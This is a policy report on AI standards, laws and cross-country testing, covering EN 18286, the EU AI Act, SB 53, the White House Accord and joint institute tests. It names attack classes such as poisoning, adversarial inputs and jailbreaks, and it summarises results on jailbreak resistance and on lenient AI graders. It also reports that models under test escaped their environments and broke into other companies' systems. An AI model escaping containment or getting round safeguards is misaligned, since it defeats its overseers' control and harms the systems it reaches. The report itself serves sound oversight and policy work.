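EN 18286 is the first standard written to support the EU's AI Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It was published in July 2026 and sets requirements for a *quality management system*, the procedures a provider uses to ensure that its AI systems comply with the Act. Adam Leon Smith points out in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" here means compliance. The standard covers risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under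 the AI Act*.

EN 18286 is closely related to ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) explains that ISO/IEC 42001 is a general framework for governing AI across an organisation, while EN 18286 concentrates on what the EU AI Act requires of particular systems. A company that follows EN 18286 can benefit from a presumption of conformity with the matching part of the Act. The Commission gave the standard the status needed for this presumption from 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

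EN 18286 is a standard for high-risk systems, not for frontier models as such. The Act uses "high-risk" mainly for sensitive uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the standard as primarily for organisations that put such systems on the market or into service. A firm that built a recruitment tool on Fable 5 could apply the standard to that tool, but Fable 5 does not become a high-risk system just because it is powerful.

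The public enquiry on the draft opened on 30 October 2025, seven weeks late, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18286*, which then listed a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027. The standard was published six months before that date, but the final part of the process, from enquiry to publication, still took about nine months.

The second text, EN 18282, deals with cybersecurity and is still a draft. Work began in October 2024, according to DIN's *prEN 18282*, the German standards body's project page, and a public enquiry ran until 15 July 2026. It is also mainly for high-risk systems. It leaves out conventional cybersecurity and concentrates on weaknesses peculiar to AI. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists measures against several kinds of attack:

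- *data poisoning*, in which an attacker manipulates the training data;
- *model poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- *adversarial examples*, inputs designed to make a model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, which aim to extract protected information.

These are mostly attacks on an AI system, whereas the American government was worried in June about attacks that people might carry out using one. The two overlap when someone jailbreaks a model to get help with hacking, which a measure from EN 18282 might make harder. But even a perfectly protected model could be very good at finding software flaws, and the draft's scope includes no limit on that ability.

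Readers have to buy the full draft, which costs from €149.80 at DIN (2026). Fort also complains about having to pay for standards from ISO and IEC, which are partly funded by those sales. Charging for access is awkward because these documents are supposed to let the public and poorer governments judge a company's safeguards.

### Documents that come closer to frontier models

SC 42's most relevant work is a series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2, an overview published in November 2025, helps testers choose techniques based on a system's risks (EVS, the Estonian standards body, *ISO/IEC TS 42119-2*, 2025). Part 7 will cover *red teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Part 8 bears most directly on frontier models because it concerns systems that generate text in response to prompts.

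Singapore championed Part 8 of ISO/IEC 42119. The proposal, in BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, describes current testing methods as a patchwork and aims to make assessments consistent and their results easier to compare. It combines red teaming with *benchmarking*, which scores a system against a fixed target, and cites the practice of AI safety institutes, including their joint tests of November 2024 and February 2025.

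Under the proposal, the document will not set quantities such as a minimum number of prompts, so one laboratory could try a hundred attacks on a model and another ten thousand, and both might follow the document. The risks the proposal names are fairly ordinary, such as false statements, toxic language, bias and leaks of sensitive data. It leaves room for testing misuse more generally, but it does not mention biological weapons or models that escape human control. Because it covers systems that turn text into text, it fits a chatbot better than an agent that runs programs on its own.

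The vote on the proposal closed in June 2025, according to *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8* from ISS, the Serbian standards body. Ten months later, Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) still described it as a new proposal for discussion. ISO lists it as an approved project and says a working group has prepared a draft.

ETSI has finished EN 304 223, a standard that sets baseline security requirements for AI systems. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, lists 13 principles across five stages of a system's life. They address threats such as data poisoning and hidden commands that reach a model indirectly. A frontier developer could use them, but like EN 18282, they are about protecting the system. ETSI also published a catalogue of AI threats and definitions in March 2025.

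The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a US-based professional association, play a smaller part. Fort describes the ITU's contribution in 2024 as an annual AI summit and focus groups that do preparatory work for standards. Critics thought its procedures let through weak or politically motivated proposals, and some large American companies had left the ITU. The IEEE has developed AI standards and publishes a series on software testing with ISO and IEC. Part 2 of the 42119 series applies that software testing series to AI.

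| Document | Body | Kind | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Management system | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ISO and IEC | Test method, overview | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | ISO and IEC | Test method, red teaming | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | ISO and IEC | Test method, text generation | In development |
| EN 18286 | CEN and CENELEC | Management system | Published July 2026 |
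| EN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Security requirements | Draft |
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Security requirements | Published |

No row in the table contains a performance standard for frontier models, partly because a required level of performance means little until testers agree on how to measure it. For example, developers could easily meet a standard that required them to block 99% of attacks if the test used only easy attacks.

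### China's part and Britain's plans

China and the United States both take part in SC 42. In November 2024, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, China's representative Ning Sun led Working Group 5, a post another Chinese representative had held before. One of that group's projects was a reference architecture for knowledge engineering, which has little to do with the dangers of frontier models. Americans held the committee's chair and secretariat, and both leaders of the joint group on testing were British. Such posts give their holders some influence over the pace and direction of the work, but no additional vote. The directives also require holders to set national positions aside.

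Chinese institutions also write domestic standards. Fort reports that by 2024 these included a draft specifying tests that a generative model had to pass before registration. Because these tests have a pass mark, they are closer to a performance standard than anything in the table, although a model that passes may not be safe in the sense Western institutes mean. Fort also describes American suspicion that Beijing tries to manipulate international organisations. Even so, Enterprise Singapore expected China, the United States and Britain to be among the more than 35 national bodies at SC 42's meeting in April 2026.

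The UK government published its first digital standards strategy, *Shaping Tomorrow* (2026), on 17 June 2026, while Fable 5 was still offline. The strategy runs until 2030 and includes AI among its priorities. The government wants standards that benefit Britain's economy, meet its security needs and reflect values such as free speech. It also wants the organisations that write them to stay open and led by experts. It warns, without naming a country, that some other governments use standards to extend their control over new technologies.

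The British government plans to gain influence by funding and training British experts, placing them in leading positions and building a coalition that includes developing countries. It will report on progress every year. It regards EN 304 223 as a model of success because the standard draws on a British code of practice and British officials contributed heavily to it.

The strategy is much less specific about frontier models, for which it proposes no standard. It says that Britain's approach to digital standards is "unlikely to change significantly". Its annex of British organisations involved in standards omits the AI Security Institute, which tests more frontier models than any listed body. The omission may not mean much, because the annex does list the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the strategy also gives the institute no role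 in writing standards.

### A larger role for AI safety institutes?

Fort had argued two years earlier that the institutes should have such a task. Fort's reasons were that they employ people who understand frontier models, already work with one another, and, as public bodies, can represent the public interest against the companies that dominate the drafting. Fort proposed three ways to involve them and judged each by its *responsiveness* (how well it keeps up with AI), its *legitimacy* (whether enough countries and interests take part for others to trust it) and its *expertise*.

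| Who would write the standards | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes of the Seoul Declaration's signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| SC 42, with institutes as advisers | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpretability |

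The ratings are Fort's own judgements. *Interpretability*, the study of how a model arrives at its output, is an odd example because, according to the paper, the American standards agency, NIST, thought the subject needed more basic research before anyone could standardise it. The general trade-off is still convincing. A small group of similar countries can agree quickly, but other countries have less reason to accept the result.

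Fort did not expect any one track to prevail. The small group could write a standard first and then submit it to SC 42, and the institutes would keep the tracks consistent with each other.

SC 42 has been slow, as Fort predicted, but also productive. It had 31 published standards in August 2024 and now has 45, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. Part 8 of the testing series comes close to the combination Fort hoped for, because the institutes tried out methods together and Singapore then used their experience in a proposal to a committee that includes China.

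The prediction about the small group has been less accurate. Fort thought the institutes of like-minded countries were well placed to agree on thresholds, provided that governments widened their mandates and gave them more staff. Those governments still have no shared thresholds, so similar values and high expertise were evidently not enough. The summits have not produced a joint American and Chinese standard for incidents either.

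Fort's three options also left out the route that produced the European standards. CEN and CENELEC wrote EN 18286 because the Commission had asked for a standard to support a law. EN 304 223 grew out of one government's code of practice, with help from that government's cybersecurity agency. In both cases a public authority had already decided roughly what the standard should achieve, and the standards body worked out the details. No government has yet set such a goal for the strength of a frontier model's safeguards.

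The institutes could take a greater part in drafting standards without waiting for new mandates. Some outside organisations, including the OECD, the IEEE and the European Commission, have a status at SC 42 that lets them propose new standards and appoint experts to working groups, but not vote. The Network is not on ISO's list of these organisations. If it joined them, it could propose a test method in its own name instead of relying on a member such as Singapore.

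## How laws and official agreements give a standard force

ISO, CEN and ETSI cannot make a frontier developer follow the standards they publish. A legislature, a regulator or a customer can, and a company can also bind itself by signing an agreement. The European Union has the most developed legal system for giving standards force. California requires the largest developers to explain how they use standards, and the White House relies on a signed commitment.

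### From voluntary document to duty

The simplest method is for a legislature to copy the contents of a voluntary document into law, as California roughly did with the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. The copied text then stays the same until the legislature amends it, even if everyone else uses a newer version.

A law can instead refer to a standard by name. If it cites a particular edition, lawmakers know what they are approving, but the law becomes outdated along with that edition. If it cites whichever edition is newest, the law stays current, but the standards body can change people's legal position without a vote in parliament. Texas took the second approach in its AI law, in force since January 2026. The law gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation through testing or internal review and substantially complies with the latest generative AI profile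 from NIST, the American standards agency, or with another recognised framework.

*Presumption of conformity* is a stronger version of the same idea. Following the standard remains voluntary, but the authorities must assume that whoever follows it meets the matching legal duty, unless someone shows otherwise. The EU uses this method for products from toys to lifts, and now for EN 18286. That standard spells out a duty that, according to BSI, the AI Act does not define in detail.

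Buyers can also make a standard compulsory for their suppliers without a law. A hospital does this if it signs only with suppliers certified under ISO/IEC 42001. When the buyer is a government, the effect can reach a whole market. Under South Korea's AI law, public bodies are to give priority to certified products when they buy AI for sensitive uses.

Last, a company can sign a commitment. How much the commitment binds the company depends on its legal backing, which differs a great deal between the European and American examples.

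### What the EU AI Act requires of frontier models

The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with heavier duties for those that pose *systemic risk*, meaning large-scale harm that could spread through the EU. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

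The provider of such a model has four duties beyond the paperwork that applies to general-purpose models at large:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking it, "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art";
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and tampering.

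The first duty depends on standard test methods, but the Act names none. Parts 7 and 8 of ISO/IEC 42119 might eventually provide them. For now, the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs this chapter writes a safety framework and gives it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. For each model, the company first identifies the risks, which must include the four the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It then tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, and compares the result with limits it has set in advance. It may go ahead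 only if it finds the risk acceptable with a margin for error. It reports all this to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally before release.

The company must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched early and found nobody suitable. The Code requires a first incident report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm.

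As in Seoul, each company chooses its own limits, but here a regulator reads the company's reasoning and can ask for more or object. This is a substantial improvement on only requiring companies to publish their frameworks.

### Why a code is weaker than a harmonised standard

A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the Commission has requested for a particular law. CEN, CENELEC or ETSI writes it, the Commission checks it against the request, and the EU's Official Journal publishes its reference. It then carries the presumption of conformity, but only for the duties it covers. A member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard falls short, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference.

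A code gives providers less protection than a harmonised standard because it creates no legal presumption that they comply. Under Article 55 of the Act, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission and the member states judged the Code adequate for this purpose in August 2025, so signatories have an accepted way to argue that they comply.

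For example, if a harmonised standard specified which attacks to try on the classifier that guards Fable 5 and how many it had to block, Anthropic could show its test records, and the Commission would have to explain why they were not enough. Under the Code, Anthropic describes tests of its own choosing and the Commission decides whether they reflect the state of the art, so Anthropic has to argue that they do, though it might well succeed.

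Signing still brings practical advantages. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and it takes their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must prove compliance another way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and should expect more questions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

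Legal force also changes who may read a standard. In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the public interest required the Commission to disclose four of them, mostly about toys. The Code is free to read, but if a standard for frontier models ever becomes a harmonised standard, complaints about having to pay to read it will be much harder to dismiss.

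### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the provider must give access to the model, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can require the provider to reduce a risk or to withdraw or recall the model, and it can restrict the model in the EU. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

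The Commission could take action against Fable 5 in Europe similar to the action Howard Lutnick took worldwide in June. The main difference is that the Commission would be enforcing published duties, would have to hear the company before fining it, and would face review in court. The duties are still loose enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether a given jailbreak breached them.

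### Does the Act reach tests before release?

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed cases in which a model under test got out of its test environment and into other people's systems. These were the worst incidents of 2026, and the drafters of the AI Act probably did not consider whether the law would cover them. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exclusion puts such tests outside the law.

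Their reading fits the wording well, because a model that no customer can use is not on the market. The exclusion exists so that developers can experiment without a regulator supervising every run.

One of three replies relies on the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. A simulation that leaks by mistake does not easily fit that definition, even when the model breaks into a real company's server and so is certainly operating in real-world conditions.

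Another reply is that the duties on systemic risk cover the model's whole life. The Act's preamble refers to assessing risk along the entire lifecycle, and the Commission's guidelines start that lifecycle with the main training run. The duty to notify can also arise before release. On this view, the specific rules for dangerous models would mean little if the general exclusion removed all duties before release. But a preamble and guidelines cannot override an article.

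The last reply is narrower but may be enough in practice. Once a company releases the model, it has to show that it assessed the risks properly, and its evidence is largely the tests it ran before release. The Commission can then ask what happened in those tests. The exclusion also does not protect a company that was testing a model already on sale.

If that is right, the Act has a real gap only for models that a company never releases. This gap matters because a developer can keep its most capable model for internal use. Until the Court of Justice rules on the question, a provider can reasonably argue that it may refuse to discuss a test of an unreleased model.

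### California's SB 53

Most American frontier developers are based in California, so they are subject to its law. Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each of these large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The first item the statute lists is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

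This is a very mild reference to standards, because the law does not name a standard or require anyone to adopt one. A developer could write that it follows ISO/IEC 42001, or that it has looked at the available standards and finds them unsuited to frontier models, and either answer would seem to satisfy the clause.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must comply with its own published framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If Anthropic's framework says it tests its classifiers by a certain published method, the law requires Anthropic to use that method but does not require it of a competitor that never mentioned it. Companies therefore have some reason to promise little. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older, more ambitious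 policy as a voluntary document.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design as a way of gathering evidence. The companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to choose their methods, requires them to disclose what they did, and gives public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report also concedes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Verification is the harder part of the design because it requires people who can test a frontier model.

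SB 53 also contains a small equivalence rule between state and federal law. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document meets the state duty by complying with it, and violates SB 53 if it fails to comply.

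The rule covers only incident reports, so California cannot use it to accept a federal substitute for the safety framework. The state also cannot use it to accept a report made to Brussels. The law relies more on outside standards for its definitions. Each year the state's technology department must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model". It must consider the thresholds in international standards and align with federal definitions where they suit the law's purpose.

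### South Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the Asian law most similar to these. Developers of systems above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for handling accidents and send the results to the science ministry. The government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, with some further criteria. The ministry can also draw up AI standards and recommend them to companies, but under the Act, following them creates no presumption of conformity.

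Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for developers. It directs the government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms. In practice, this lets the G7's Hiroshima code officially inform Japanese policy, but the code remains voluntary.

China relies most directly on a written test. A provider must pass a security assessment and register before it offers an influential generative AI service to the public. The regulations do not name a standard, but officials judge applicants by one that became national standard GB/T 45654 in 2025. The "T" marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but a provider that ignored it would struggle to register. An earlier version, from 2024, required the provider to test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political content, discrimination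 and infringement of rights, so a high score would give another government almost no evidence about whether the model could help build a weapon.

### The White House Accord

The United States has no general federal law on frontier models. President Trump opposes one and Congress is at an impasse, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The federal government has two voluntary arrangements instead.

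The older one dates from an executive order of 2 June 2026. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order invites developers to give national security agencies up to 30 days with their most cyber-capable models before release, but creates no power to approve or block a launch. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law, not the order, to restrict Fable 5. The order's evaluation framework is also secret, so foreign governments cannot adopt it or judge results that depend on it. In August, when the White House went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", according to Fortune (2026). On 9 September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*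 (2026), from a group of advocates, was still asking for its release.

The newer arrangement is public and two pages long. On 29 September, Trump, the heads or founders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) Some accounts, including Duball's, call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which is its subtitle. The full title appears in Chinese in *加强对前沿人工智能模型的安全管控 美国多家科技企业签署协议* (2026), a report of the signing by the Beijing newspaper 新京报.

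The Accord sets out four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release, and makes sure they do not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that this monitoring works. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator checks it again. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives all the reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems. Because the first layer includes training, the Accord covers escapes during testing more clearly than the AI Act does.

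The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum standards for those controls in place and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish.

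The January standards will be company policies, not the common standard that governments have been promising since 2023. The White House statement, which Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company can write its own, so six companies could meet the deadline with six different documents.

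That also limits the audits. An auditor normally checks a company against a document that somebody else wrote. Here the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards are due, and the auditors will check them against the companies' own rules. Such an audit can still show whether a monitoring system catches what it should, which would have been useful to know before the escapes of 2026, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's minimum is as strict as Meta's.

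Nothing in the Accord penalises a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as "a start". In an NPR interview quoted by Duball, Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability and regulation will reduce the harm. Londono (2026) welcomes the Accord as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, but finds that it leaves questions unanswered.

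He may be right, because the Accord could gain force without a new federal law. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. If they settle on a common text, it will look very much like an "industry-consensus best practice" under SB 53, which requires each large developer to explain in its framework how it incorporates such practices. A developer that says in its framework that it follows the text will have made an enforceable promise. The Accord also says that governments may eventually turn its measures into law.

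### One developer under four regimes

Suppose Anthropic has signed both the EU Code and the Accord, and releases a new frontier model in Europe, California and South Korea in early 2027. It does not offer its models in China, so the Chinese test does not apply. The table shows how far each document would help the model meet the requirements in these places, assuming the model is above the Korean threshold.

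| Document | EU AI Act and Code | SB 53 | White House Accord | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required; goes to the AI Office | Required; public | Could contain the minimum internal standards | Could describe the risk process |
| Report on the new model | Required, normally before release | Required by release; public | Not required | Could supply the results owed to the ministry |
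| Outside assessor's report | Usually required, on the model | Developer must disclose any use of assessors | Required in effect, on the controls | Not required |
| Incident report | Required in 2 to 15 days | Required, normally in 15 days | Not required | Accident-handling process required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supporting evidence only | Could appear in the framework as a standard used | Could help the auditor | Supporting evidence only |
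| EN 18286 | No presumption for the model itself | Could appear in the framework | Could help the auditor | No special status |

The safety framework is the best candidate for a single document. The Code and SB 53 both call for thresholds, safeguards, security measures and named responsibilities, and Anthropic could add a chapter on internal controls for the Accord. It would have to follow the stricter rule each time, for instance by covering harmful manipulation, which the Code includes but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not. California also lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from the public copy, while the AI Office can ask to see them, so the document would need a public version and an unredacted one. The obstacle is legal caution, because California's attorney general can hold Anthropic to every sentence it adds to satisfy Brussels.

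The report on a new model is nearly as easy to share between Europe and California. SB 53 expressly lets developers include the required information in a larger document, such as the *system card* they already publish with a new model. Anthropic could use the same tests for the European Model Report and the Californian disclosure.

Incident-reporting rules do not match well across jurisdictions. If a model under test broke into a company's server and nobody was hurt, Anthropic might have to report it to the EU within five days, depending on which reading of Article 2(8) is correct, but might not have to report it to California, because most of the state's definition of a critical incident requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. The Accord has no reporting rules, so it cannot serve as the federal equivalent of California's.

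What the outside assessor's report covers depends largely on the contract. The Code calls for tests of the model and the Accord for an audit of the company's controls, but one firm could do both in one visit, and Anthropic could also cite the findings in California. Each authority would still judge the findings independently. The AI Office could find the tests too easy even if Anthropic's board committee accepted them, and neither would have to explain its decision to the other.

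## Making test results comparable between government institutes

Two authorities that read the same assessor's report on a frontier model may still reach different conclusions. Agreement is even harder if each has its own report, because testers who make slightly different choices can get very different scores from the same model. Since November 2024, institutes from nine countries and the EU have worked on this problem through the Network. They have published three joint tests, which show how easily scores diverge, and one guidance document.

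### What comparability means

Two test results are *comparable* if a difference between them reflects a difference between the models tested. Suppose the British institute reports that one model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and Singapore's institute reports that another model solved 60%. If the results are comparable, the second model is better at these tasks. Otherwise, it may have scored higher only because Singapore's institute gave it more time.

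Comparable results may still not be repeatable or valid. A test is *repeatable* if the same laboratory gets the same result each time it runs the test. Two institutes could have repeatable tests and still disagree every time, because each consistently runs its test in its own way. A test is *valid* if it measures what its users think it measures. Every institute could give a model the same multiple-choice virology quiz and get the same score, but that score might be a poor measure of whether the model could help someone make a weapon.

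Institutes that want comparable results have to match at least seven things, or record them so that others can allow for the differences.

| To hold fixed | How a difference can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Companies update their models, and a hosting firm may run a compressed copy that performs worse |
| Prompts | Clearer instructions or worked examples often raise the score |
| Tools | A model that can run programs may solve tasks that it cannot solve in text alone |
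| Number of attempts | Each further attempt is another chance to succeed |
| Language | Both abilities and safeguards vary between languages |
| Scoring | Two graders may disagree about the same answer |
| Effort spent drawing out abilities | A team that spends weeks improving its prompts may find abilities that another team misses |

Evaluators call the work in the last row *elicitation*.

Two institutes can test the same model correctly and still report very different success rates if they allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. An institute that counts single attempts reports a success rate of 10%. An institute that allows ten attempts, and counts the task as solved if any of them succeeds, reports about 65%, because the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

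Such figures can even make the less dangerous of two models look more dangerous. If the first institute tests a more dangerous model that succeeds in 30% of single attempts, the published figures will be 30% for that model and 65% for the less dangerous one.

For a single task, anyone who knows the number of attempts can convert between the success rate per attempt and the chance of succeeding at least once. For a set of tasks, the average success rate is not enough to do this. A model that averages 10% on a hundred tasks might solve each one in a tenth of its attempts, in which case allowing ten attempts would raise its score to about 65%. It might instead solve ten tasks every time and the rest never, in which case more attempts would leave its score at 10%. A foreign institute therefore needs the results for each task.

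The ten-attempt figure better reflects the threat from an attacker who can retry without penalty, while the single-attempt figure is more useful when a first failure would expose the attacker.

### The Network and its new name

The founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Francisco in November 2024 and issued its *Mission statement* (2024) on the 21st. They came from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the membership has not changed. China and India are not members, although India has its own institute.

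The members changed the Network's name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* interprets it as a shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks towards comparable measurement.

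The word "safety" was removed from the name, as it had been from the names of the British and American institutes earlier that year. But the work changed less than the name did, since in all three joint tests, which took place before the renaming, the institutes had already been more interested in methods than in whether the models were safe.

The members also have their own interests. In February 2026, NIST (2026) announced that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement science.

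### The first joint test, November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. They chose public benchmarks that were probably too easy for it, because they wanted to study the process of joint testing. The results appear in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

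All three institutes tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by showing it eight worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the American one. The British and American margins of error were about half a point, so chance was unlikely to explain Singapore's lower score.

The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers. They had also used different rules for *parsing*, in which software extracts the final answer from the text. A model that reasons correctly but reaches the length limit before giving its answer gets no credit. Once the institutes used the same settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, almost the same as the American score.

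The testers deliberately varied the prompts on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it contains.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |
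| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |

The American team scored 9.4 points higher than the British team, though neither had a bug to fix. The Americans had put more effort into elicitation, which may account for most of the difference. The institutes concluded that they should report the spread of scores across several prompting strategies.

Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute supplied the worked reasoning in English for every language, so the prompts may have caused part of the gap.

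### The second joint test, February 2025

Singapore led a larger exercise to test whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists Japan and Britain as joint leaders. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The paper does not list the United States as a participant.

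*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Another AI model graded each answer as acceptable or not, followed by human annotators. When the two grades differed, the institutes used the human one.

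On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but the report does not identify which model was which. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but the results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. Jailbreak resistance was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

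AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The AI grader often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. For example, when asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair, one model recommended consulting a professional but also explained what the test would need. The AI grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the act. If one institute used AI graders and another used people, they could report different levels of safety in Japanese for the same answers.

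Even human graders differed in some of their assumptions. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers in the legal and cultural setting of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense as tests. Most languages also had few annotators, and the published results come from a single run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

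### The third joint test, July 2025

The same nine participants next tested *agents*, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) records that they published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver. Singapore led the half of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the half on hacking.

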